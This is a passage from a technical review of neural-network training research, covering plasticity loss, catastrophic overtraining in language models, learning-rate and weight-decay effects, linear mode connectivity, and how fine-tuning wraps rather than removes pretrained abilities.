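Most of these experiments switch abruptly from one task to an unrelated one. Real conditions often change more slowly. For example, Liu and Mou (2026) point out in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that words acquire new meanings while the old ones remain in use. They argue that the standard tests overstate loss of plasticity.

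In the first test, which switched tasks abruptly, a four-layer network memorised random labels for 5,120 handwritten digits, then new random labels for the same digits, and so on. After 50 such tasks, its accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to chance. Because the labels were random, there was no pattern to generalise, so the drop was purely a failure to fit.

In the gradual version, Liu and Mou inserted 50 small steps between one set of labels and the next. For an image whose label changed from 3 to 8, the target a quarter of the way through was 55% for 3 and 5% for every other digit. Halfway through, it was 10% for each of the ten digits, and then the probability of 8 rose to 100%. Where labels could not change gradually, they blended the pixels of the old and new images or trained on a changing mixture of examples from both tasks.

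Networks lost less plasticity when the transitions between tasks were smoother. With abrupt changes, accuracy on the digits dropped sharply after about 20 tasks. A single intermediate step helped somewhat, and 50 steps kept accuracy close to perfect, with a slight decline after task 35. Gradual transitions matched or beat the usual remedies in the other tests, which included larger image networks and a one-block transformer that learned to encode text. All results are averages over five runs.

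Liu and Mou explain this with the loss landscape. An abrupt change replaces the landscape and can leave the weights in a poor valley of the new one. If the landscape shifts only slightly, the weights are still inside the same valley, and gradient descent brings them to its new lowest point before the next shift. They prove that this works for any number of shifts, provided each one is a small enough warping of the previous landscape, which preserves every valley and its depth. The theorem therefore excludes cases like the one-gene switch, where a smoothly rising signal made a valley disappear. It also does not strictly cover the fading labels, because they change the valley's depth. With the usual classification loss, the lowest possible value rises from 0 to about 2.3 when all ten classes become equally likely. The evidence for the fading-label tests is therefore experimental.

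Other results show that abrupt changes are not necessary for loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues tested a regression task in which one input changed at a time, at long intervals. The error still rose for all six types of unit they tried, and with ReLU units it reached the level of a linear network. The learning network had only five hidden units, which may have made the task unusually hard. The simulated robot's performance also collapsed when the friction never changed, although the robot's own behaviour did change what it experienced. Abrupt changes seem to make the problem much worse, and the standard tests are a poor guide to how quickly it would appear in practice.

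Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity builds up over many tasks, and that in the first few tasks a network usually benefits from earlier learning. They therefore expect methods like theirs to help little when a developer pretrains a network once and fine-tunes it on a smaller dataset.

### What a reset sacrifices

Resetting all the weights restores plasticity but discards everything the network has learned, including anything that would have helped with the next task. On the 5,000th pair of photographs, a fully reset network reached almost the same accuracy as one trained with continual backpropagation, but it needed about 125 passes through the data instead of ten.

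How much is lost by resetting a network depends on whether the old data are still available. Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues found in 2022 that many reinforcement-learning systems do better if researchers occasionally reset the network but keep its store of past experience, from which it can relearn. A system that keeps little past experience, like the simulated robot's, would have to start again from nothing.

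Resetting part of a network can be enough because its units do not contribute equally. A dead unit adds nothing to the output, so replacing it does no harm, and the replacement can learn. Replacing a unit with a low score does little damage because the unit adds little, and the other units can make up for it. Continual backpropagation also kept the average size of the weights down and the effective rank high, so its benefits went beyond reviving dead units.

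Results depend on which units are reset. In a preliminary comparison on the robot, Dohare and colleagues tried ReDo, which periodically resets inactive units according to a different score. Even when ReDo was combined with a penalty on large weights, the robot's performance declined, and it was worse than with the penalty alone. ReDo also did poorly on the text tasks of Liu and Mou, who suggest that units in transformers seldom go completely silent, so it has little to reset.

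Because continual backpropagation scores units on current data, it may also reset a unit that mattered for an earlier task but seems useless for the present one. The method preserves the ability to learn but does nothing to prevent forgetting. Dohare and colleagues suggest scoring units by their usefulness over a longer period, but they have not tested this.

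## Long pretraining and the difficulty of fine-tuning language models

Dohare and colleagues expected loss of plasticity to matter little when a developer pretrains a network once and then fine-tunes it, because the loss builds up over many tasks. Language models are a test of this expectation because a single pretraining run can be extremely long. Its length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model is trained on. A widely used estimate from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens per weight. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out that Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The extra training makes a small model more capable while keeping it cheap to run.

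After a long pretraining run, a model might be harder to fine-tune because it learns new material more slowly, or because it learns just as fast but loses more of what it already knew. Researchers have found signs of both, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Eight languages in rotation

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested whether language models learn more slowly after long training. They trained eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting the 40-billion-token cycle again with new English text.

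After each cycle, they copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. They recorded the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text during training, then discarded the copy. They measured plasticity by the area under this loss curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster. They also reset the optimiser's running averages before each language, so leftover averages cannot explain a slowdown.

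Training on the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, but after a while, further training made it harder. The turning point came later in larger models. In the table, each 5-billion-token stretch of one language counts as a task.

| Weights (millions) | Turning point (tasks) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 |
| 27 | 16 |
| 39 | 18 |
| 53 | 54 |
| 83 | 54 |
| 106 | 62 |
| 314 | 118 |

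The researchers fitted a power law to these points,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where T is the number of tasks at the turning point and P the number of weights. For one billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion weights, T is about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the size of a model delays the turning point by a factor of only about 1.8. The researchers conclude that scale postpones the problem but does not prevent it.

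### Small changes and a long extrapolation

The changes behind this law are small. The 53-million-weight model's area was at most 0.5% smaller than after its first cycle, and the largest model's was at most a little over 1.5% smaller. The choice of language made as much difference, as a 12-million-weight model had a 2% larger area after training on Japanese alone than after training on English alone. To reduce this noise, the researchers smoothed the results and located the turning points using only probes that followed Chinese, German or Russian, which affect Vietnamese to a similar degree.

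A model learns Vietnamese best at its turning point, and becomes worse at learning it than it was early in training only later. The 27-million-weight model reached its turning point after 80 billion tokens but took 320 billion to fall back to its first-cycle level.

The extrapolation is also long, since one billion weights is three times the size of the largest model the researchers tested and seven billion is 22 times. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, and with only eight points its 95% range runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. That range includes 1, so the data do not rule out a turning point that grows in proportion to model size, which would weaken the case for diminishing returns. Standard regression formulas applied to the same eight points give a turning point of about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens for a one-billion-weight model and about 2 to 44 trillion for a seven-billion-weight model.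 The power law predicted left-out models better than the three other curves the researchers tried. With a logarithmic curve, the second-best predictor, the turning point for one billion weights would be only 0.64 trillion tokens.

The loss also occurred without abrupt switches between languages. When the researchers trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight, these models also eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its starting level, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Ordinary pretraining is more like the constant mixture, so this result is more relevant to most developers, although it comes from very small models.

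None of the internal measures tracked the decline in learning in every model. In the 106-million-weight model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse, and in the 53-million-weight model it grew for several cycles while learning improved. Inactive units accumulated in single layers, and some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use) came to focus on almost no tokens or to spread their attention evenly over all of them. These changes started before the turning point in some models and after it in others.

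### Worse after instruction tuning

Springer and colleagues studied larger models and the kind of fine-tuning that developers do in practice. OLMo-1B is an open model with about one billion weights, and its developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, and chose the learning rate that worked best for each copy.

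Before fine-tuning, the copies kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion copy on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining brought no lasting benefit. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

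Springer and colleagues saw no such drop in OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights, at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one may not have trained long enough. Both results are compatible with the multilingual law, which puts the turning points at 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger. This support is weak because the law's margins of error are wide and Springer and colleagues measured something different.

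### Adding noise to the weights

The OLMo-1B copies all came from one run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so later copies had both more training text and a lower learning rate. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, each with its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero by the end.

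Springer and colleagues then added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise worsened predictions more in models that had trained for longer. They call this progressive sensitivity.

Longer training still helps when a little noise is added to the weights, because the improvement from training exceeds the extra damage from the noise, but with more noise a model trained for less time does better. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 and a curvature of 10 in the direction of the noise, and further training would lower the loss to 2.90 but raise the curvature to 40. Noise with variance v adds half the curvature times v to the loss. At v = 0.004, the loss is 3.02 for the original model and 2.98 for the longer-trained one. At v = 0.01, the losses are 3.05 and 3.10, so the longer-trained model has the higher loss.

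Springer and colleagues derived the same effect for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also requires larger weights, which amplify any noise in the other layer. If each layer is a d × d matrix and the noise has variance γ², this adds 2dγ²σ to the loss after noise. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss after noise only if σ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 2, so a feature of strength 5 lowers this loss by 15, while one of strength 1 raises it by 1. As training continues, the network learns weaker and weaker features, and eventually each new one raises the loss after noise.

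In the small models, fine-tuning had an effect similar to that of random noise. At a fixed learning rate, it damaged the prediction of web text more after longer pretraining. A smaller learning rate reduced the damage but often left the model worse at the new task. When Springer and colleagues picked the best learning rate for each new task, very long pretraining still led to worse prediction of web text in four of six cases and worse results on the new task in two.

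### Easily damaged is not the same as fixed in place

A committed cell changes type only under a strong intervention. An overtrained language model is almost the opposite, because the same intervention changes it more than it would a less trained model and destroys more of what it had learned.

When Springer and colleagues taught the OLMo-1B copies to answer questions about pictures, those with longer pretraining scored better on the new task, so they had not lost the ability to learn it. But they forgot more in the process, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the copies with extra pretraining ended up worse than those whose pretraining had stopped earlier.

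*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* equates catastrophic overtraining with loss of plasticity, which is only partly right. The lower AlpacaEval scores do show that the model did worse on the task it was learning, but following instructions also draws on general language ability, which fine-tuning may have damaged. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) offers more direct evidence of impaired learning, since it reports that overtrained models benefit less from further pretraining.

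Longer pretraining can make a network either more or less stable during fine-tuning. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that it made small image networks more stable, but could make two kinds of language model, MultiBERT and OLMo, less stable. Long pretraining therefore does not always protect what a model has learned, and whether a particular behaviour survives fine-tuning has to be tested separately.

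### Too many tokens or too low a learning rate

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reproduced the greater forgetting after long pretraining but traced it mainly to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. In plain gradient descent, a learning rate η is stable only where the curvature of the loss is below 2/η. The valleys of the toy loss (w² − 1)² have a curvature of 8 at the bottom, so the weight could not settle there at rates above 0.25. Lowering the rate raises this limit, so the network can move into regions of higher curvature, where a fine-tuning step of a given size has a larger effect.

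Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Springer and colleagues used a similar noise test, so the finding that longer-trained models are sharper mostly confirms progressive sensitivity. The new evidence is about when sharpness rises. SmolLM3 (three billion weights) and Apertus (eight billion) both trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat during that time and rose steeply when the learning rate came down. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also rose suddenly at that point, although the model had been training on more text all along.

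They also fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights at different learning rates until each reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned at higher rates lost more of their general ability, and their internal representations rotated further from the originals. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that still gives good results on the new task. They acknowledge that their evidence linking the falling learning rate to sharpness is correlational, and they did not measure how well the fine-tuned models did on unseen examples of the new task.

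Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, changed the schedule directly by pretraining models with one and eight billion weights at a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. They compared them with models whose rate fell in the usual ways, choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each model. Some models also went through midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data between pretraining and fine-tuning. The table shows how the constant rate compared with the best falling schedule on each measure.

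| Model and training | Average test score before fine-tuning | Average test score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with midtraining | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with midtraining | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 500 billion | −0.3 | +1.4 |

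Every model trained at a constant learning rate did worse before fine-tuning and better after it. Lowering the rate only during midtraining also hurt the final results. The eight-billion-weight model trained this way had the best scores before fine-tuning, but afterward scored 2.5 points lower than the model whose rate never fell. Among the one-billion-weight models, sharper ones tended to do worse after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71).

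The gains are modest, and Yano and colleagues compared learning rate schedules for the same amount of text. Their results show that a falling learning rate makes fine-tuning less effective, but not that a constant rate would prevent catastrophic overtraining.

Two other results suggest that the learning rate is not the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended training at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were more sensitive. This result is inconclusive, because a longer schedule has more steps at each low rate, which may give sharpness more time to build up. The multilingual models were trained at a constant rate after each warm-up and still became slower to learn Vietnamese. Slower learning and greater fragility may therefore have separate causes.

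### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is another pretraining setting that affects later fine-tuning. In the AdamW optimiser, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. At the usual λ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that received no further gradient updates would halve in about 23,000 steps. At λ = 1, it would halve in about 2,300 steps. Stronger decay therefore makes the weights depend more on recent training.

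In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed FIRE, pretrained models with different strengths of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including one on safety. The table shows which of these strengths worked best for each purpose.

| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for reasoning after fine-tuning |
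|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The longer-trained OLMo-2 model shows the conflict most clearly. Its pretraining loss was lowest with the usual decay of 0.1 (2.609, compared with 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0), but it did noticeably better after fine-tuning with either of the higher decay values.

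Han and colleagues suggest several reasons. Stronger weight decay made it easier for a linear classifier to extract information such as a text's topic from the model's internal signals. It also narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and on new text, a sign of less memorising. Finally, it lowered the rank of the matrices that control attention, by about half for one of them at λ = 1. The lower rank is surprising because Dohare and colleagues found that the rank of a layer's outputs fell as networks lost plasticity. The two ranks measure different things, but a low rank evidently does not always mean that a network has lost plasticity.

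These experiments measured how well models learned new tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much the models forgot. They also stopped at 140 tokens per weight, far fewer than the roughly 3,000 at which OLMo-1B got worse. The best decay strength fell as training became longer, and Han and colleagues caution that, in very long runs, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity. The multilingual models all used a decay of 0.1, and the researchers suggest stronger decay as one possible remedy.

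### Switching objectives gradually

A developer who receives an overtrained model cannot change how it was pretrained, but can change how fine-tuning begins. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, blend the old objective into the new one. If J_s is the pretraining loss and J_t the fine-tuning loss, the model trains on

(1 − α)J_s + αJ_t,

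where α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning. For the single weight whose loss changes from (w − 3)² to (w + 1)², the lowest point of the blend is 3 − 4α, so it slides from 3 to −1 instead of jumping.

The single weight ends at −1 either way, but a large network can satisfy the new objective with many different weight settings, so the training path can affect how much of its old ability it keeps. Patil and colleagues tested this on copies of OLMo-1B with different amounts of pretraining and found that the gradual switch reduced the damage from overtraining. Their method removes the old objective completely by the end, because keeping it throughout can stop the model from specialising. It needs some of the original pretraining data, which a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model may not have.

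## When a training run settles into one region of solutions

Ordinary training constrains a large network's weights no more than fine-tuning does, so two runs can reach the same accuracy with very different weights. Researchers can measure when a run settles on one group of these possible solutions.

### Copying a run partway through

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a test they call instability analysis. It has three steps:

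1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, giving each the training images in a different random order and with different random alterations.
3. Mix the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measure the error of each mixture.

If two networks have final weights W₁ and W₂, the mixtures αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α from 0 to 1, form a straight line between them. The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two ends. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

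In the toy loss (w² − 1)², two copies that end at −1 and +1 have a barrier of 1 between them, because the loss halfway between them is 1. Two copies that both end at −1 have no barrier between them. Random noise can send copies near w = 0 into different valleys, but small amounts of noise can't do this once the weight is well down one slope.

Frankle and colleagues called a network stable from step k if the error barrier between copies made at that step was below 2%, averaged over nine combinations of random starts and data orders. When they made the copies at the very start of training, the error on the path between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. All the networks became stable later in training, as measured on unseen images.

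| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable somewhat later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they tested.

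Settling into one region of solutions is the closest measured counterpart of commitment in a cell. Fontaine and colleagues define commitment as crossing a basin's boundary. Instability analysis tests for the same property by training identical copies of a network on differently ordered data and checking whether they reach the same region. But a new data order is a mild disturbance, and the objective stays the same. ResNet-20 settled after about five epochs, whereas the networks trained on blurred images could still recover after 20 or more. Settling into a region therefore does not prevent a network from responding to different data.

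Copies made late in training also have less training left to drift apart, which could make them look more stable than they are. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length run with the learning rate reset to its starting value. The barriers were indistinguishable from before. A high learning rate nearly closed Pawlak's blur gap, but it did not separate these copies. Both copies could still have moved together to a new region.

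Settling also affects pruning, which removes weights from a network. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20, kept the largest 16.8% of its weights, reset them to their starting values and trained again. This smaller network was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full one. When they instead reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, once the smaller network had become stable, it matched the full network.

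### How firmly a run settles

*The Butterfly Effect* replaced random data order with a disturbance of known size. Two copies of a network saw the same images in the same order, but one had slightly altered weights. At the start of training on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight produced a large barrier between the copies. The same small disturbances did much less when they came 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a very large one, equal to 10% of the scale of the starting weights, still had an effect. Commitment is therefore a matter of degree, and the step at which it occurs depends on the size of the disturbance.

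Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and wider, shallower networks made training more stable, while the Adam optimiser and weight decay made it less stable. Combining two of the stabilising choices did not remove the instability at the start of training.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) split a training set into two halves with the same mix of classes and trained two copies of one randomly initialised network, one on each half. With batches of 32 images, most of the deeper networks ended with barriers between the copies, while those with one hidden layer did not. Plain networks with three hidden layers showed no barrier on CIFAR-10 either, but their mixtures were about 16% less accurate, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Larger batches or smaller learning rates brought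 the copies back into one region.

They explain this with an estimate of training noise, g = η(N/B − 1), where η is the learning rate, N the number of images and B the batch size. With 25,000 images and a learning rate of 0.001, g is 0.78 for batches of 32 and 0.023 for batches of 1,024. Differences between the two halves add further noise, which the same settings reduce. But unequal class proportions separated the ResNets under settings that had kept them together when the halves were balanced.

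Loss barriers do not fully explain why a training run stays in one region. A curved path of low loss often connects independently trained networks, even when the loss rises along the straight line between them, yet training rarely moves along that path. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) attributes this to curvature. Suppose the loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the path and g(y) is the steepness of its sides. The floor of the path, at x = 0, is flat. But noise keeps knocking x away from 0, where the loss also depends on y, and its slope pushes y towards places where the sides are less steep. On average, y moves as if on a surface whose height is proportional to T ln g(y), where T measures the noise.

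They found such a bump in steepness between trained image networks. When they started networks partway along a low-loss path and trained them only along that path, the networks drifted back to the nearer end, sometimes while their loss rose. Smaller batches and higher learning rates sped up the return. Larger steps can therefore help a network leave a narrow valley but also hold it more firmly in a wide one.

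Di Carlo and colleagues then repeated the copying test with ResNet-20. As they moved the copying point later in training, the loss barrier shrank quickly, but the bump in curvature lasted longer. Runs that count as linearly connected can still be confined to different parts of the same region, so the percentages in the table mark an early stage of settling.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a thesis, links settling to the directions in which a network's weight matrices stretch their inputs most. Linearly connected networks share these directions, and randomly disturbing them early in training removed both the sharing and the connection. Sharing them may keep networks connected because averaging two networks keeps what they share and cancels the weaker directions, which contribute less to accuracy.

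### The same network with its units reordered

Two networks can be far apart in weight space and still compute exactly the same function. For example, a network with one input s can compute the absolute value of s by adding the outputs of two units, max(0, s) and max(0, −s). The order of the units doesn't affect the sum. But if two runs learn the units in opposite orders, averaging their weights gives both units an input weight of 0, and the averaged network always outputs 0. The barrier between the two networks is high although they behave identically. A layer of 512 units has more than 10^1,000 possible orders.

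Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, describe a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that the right reordering of hidden units would remove almost all barriers between trained networks. If so, separate regions would mostly be copies of one region, and we could infer little about a network's behaviour from which region it settled in.

There is good evidence that much of the difference between runs with different random starts comes from the order of their units. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains that the starting weights determine which unit learns which feature. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), runs with different random seeds had very similar internal representations layer by layer, scoring 0.88 to 0.99 on a standard measure of similarity, but the typical similarity between units in matching positions was about zero.

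Reordering does not always work. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first successful method needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual with a particular kind of normalisation. Later work extended the method to other image networks, and the first demonstration for transformers, in 2025, used a broader class of symmetries. Width alone may explain much of the success, since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averages of sufficiently wide networks match the originals without reordering.

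Reordering units explains little of the barriers between copies of the same run. The copies share their starting weights, so they should mostly assign features to the same units. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that aligning the units of networks that had diverged did not lower the barriers between them. Networks with higher barriers also had less similar internal representations. A better alignment method might still lower the barriers, but the researchers think this unlikely.

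The region also affects which mistakes a network makes. Hepburn and colleagues found that two ResNets from the same region gave the same wrong answer on about 20% of test images, compared with about 11% for ResNets from different random starts.

### A planted cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether a barrier indicates that two networks rely on different features. They added a 3 by 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class. A network could then classify an image by the box's position instead of the animal or vehicle. They trained some networks with the box and some without, then tested them on images with the box removed, the box moved at random, or the box kept and the rest of the image swapped. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected.

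Networks that relied on the box and networks that relied on the image were connected by a curved path of low loss, but not by a straight one, even after their units were reordered. The example with two units shows why. The correct answer is 1 if the input s is 1 or −1 and 0 if s is 0, and a cue c always equals the answer. The first network copies c with one unit and leaves the other idle. The second does not use c and adds max(0, s) and max(0, −s). Halfway along the straight line between them, the first unit computes max(0, 0.5c + 0.5s) and the second computes max(0, −0.5s), with an output weight of 0.5 on the second unit. The output is correct for s = 1, but for s = −1 the first unit gives 0 and the output is 0.25 instead of 1. Swapping the second network's units moves the error to s = 1.

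The barrier arises because the two solutions need different amounts of computation. If the answer were s, a network that copied c and one that copied s would mix without any loss. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases, so they claim only that networks with no linear connection, even after their units are reordered, must rely on different features. Linearly connected networks may or may not rely on the same ones. They proved the claim for a simplified network with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments on larger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, still describes it as a conjecture.

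They next took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without any. At small and medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their earlier versions and kept relying on the box, because the loss on clean images does not depend on how a network would respond to a box. A high learning rate produced a barrier and removed the reliance, but it can also destroy useful features from pretraining. Networks also stopped relying on the box if every pretraining image had contained one, because they had learned nothing else they could use on clean images and had to learn new features.

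Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately pushes the network out of its old region. It adds two terms to the usual loss on clean images. The first raises the loss on images with boxes, up to a set limit, at random points on the line between the current and old weights. The second makes the network's average internal response to each class more similar for images with and without the box. Both terms were necessary, because the first makes the network change its features and the second steers it away from the box.

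The table gives accuracy after pretraining with the box in 60% of the CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images. In the last row, accuracy means agreement with the box, and guessing would give 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in its usual place | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 17.5% | 73.4% |
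| Usual box, different image | 90.1% | 8.8% |

A developer who tested only on clean images would prefer the first network. The new method worked less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the pretraining images had boxes, the network followed the box on 46% of the swapped images after the new method, and on 31% after ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate. The method also requires images that contain the unwanted cue, so the developer must know what the cue is. All of these cues were artificial and easy to detect.

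### Starting from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning usually begins from weights that have already settled. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) says that fine-tuned versions of one language model tend to be linearly connected because they share a long period of training and have many weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, pretrained networks withstood disturbances orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialised networks did.

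Different training methods can also lead to the same region. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares language models post-trained with evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights, and with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method. Mixtures of the resulting models performed about as well as the originals. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports similar results for nearly all the mixture-of-experts networks it covers, in which one layer sends each input to some of several smaller networks.

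The post-training comparison tested only three mixtures between the two ends, and *Learned, Then Lost* warns that even 21 points can miss a narrow peak. Hepburn and colleagues trained networks on satellite images taken at different wavelengths and found that accuracy could drop by up to 15% even in mixtures with almost no barrier in the loss. *The Butterfly Effect* found that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to the barrier in fine-tuned language models.

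Juneja and colleagues found exceptions in which random differences in fine-tuning sent copies of one pretrained language model to different regions of solutions. According to Lubana and colleagues, those models also generalised differently because they relied on different attributes of the text. Two fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained weights can therefore learn different rules.

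## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves of pretraining

When a pretrained model stops doing something after fine-tuning, it may have lost the ability or may only have stopped using it. Testing the model's output does not distinguish these cases. The difference matters for safety training because a model that still has an unwanted ability may need very little further training to show it again.

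Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined the insides of small networks to see what fine-tuning had changed. The tasks were simple enough that the researchers knew which abilities the networks had before fine-tuning.

### A wrapper around an old ability

The main experiment used a small transformer trained on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar, a set of rules for building strings. Markers at the start of each string specified a task, such as counting how often the letter a appears. In pretraining, the model counted mostly a and sometimes b. Fine-tuning trained it to count only b, at a learning rate ten or a hundred times lower than in pretraining. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a as before and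 adding 1.

When only 0.1% of the pretraining examples for this task had involved b, the model used the shortcut, so it did well on strings with the planted pattern and badly on others. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small added step a wrapper. When 30% of the examples had involved b, the model used its existing ability to count b, and it did not use the shortcut as long as some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

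Several kinds of evidence suggested that fine-tuning had added a wrapper around the model's original ability to count a's. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons from a model fine-tuned at the lower learning rate restored its ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a layer's internal signals, could usually still recover the number of a's. The researchers also used Tracr to write a counting program directly into a transformer's weights. After fine-tuning to count b's at a low learning rate, this transformer still attended to the a's.

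The larger learning rate produced exceptions. It changed the Tracr model's attention when the fine-tuning strings offered no shortcut, and it made the count of "a" harder to recover from the other models when "b" had been rare in pretraining. The wrapper is therefore thin partly because the training steps were small. Similarly, the networks with planted image cues kept relying on those cues unless the learning rate was high.

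### Hidden or learned again

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If an ability returns within a few steps, the model may have kept it through fine-tuning, but it could also be learning a simple task from scratch.

Two networks can give nearly the same output but relearn a lost ability at different speeds. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight f and then by a weight g. Pretraining leaves f = 3 and g = 1, and fine-tuning then trains the output to be zero. Gradient descent in small steps keeps f² − g² constant, so g falls to 0 while f falls only to about 2.83. An untrained network with f = g = 0.1 also gives an output close to zero. If both networks are then trained towards the original output, the fine-tuned one gets 90% of the way there in about a fifth of the time the untrained one takes.

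The speed of recovery is therefore informative only when compared with how fast a model that never had the ability learns it. In the counting task, the control learned to count b in pretraining and then learned to count a. It needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and got there only at the larger learning rate. The fine-tuned models recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pretraining, but took about 3,000 when it had been rare, a modest advantage over the control.

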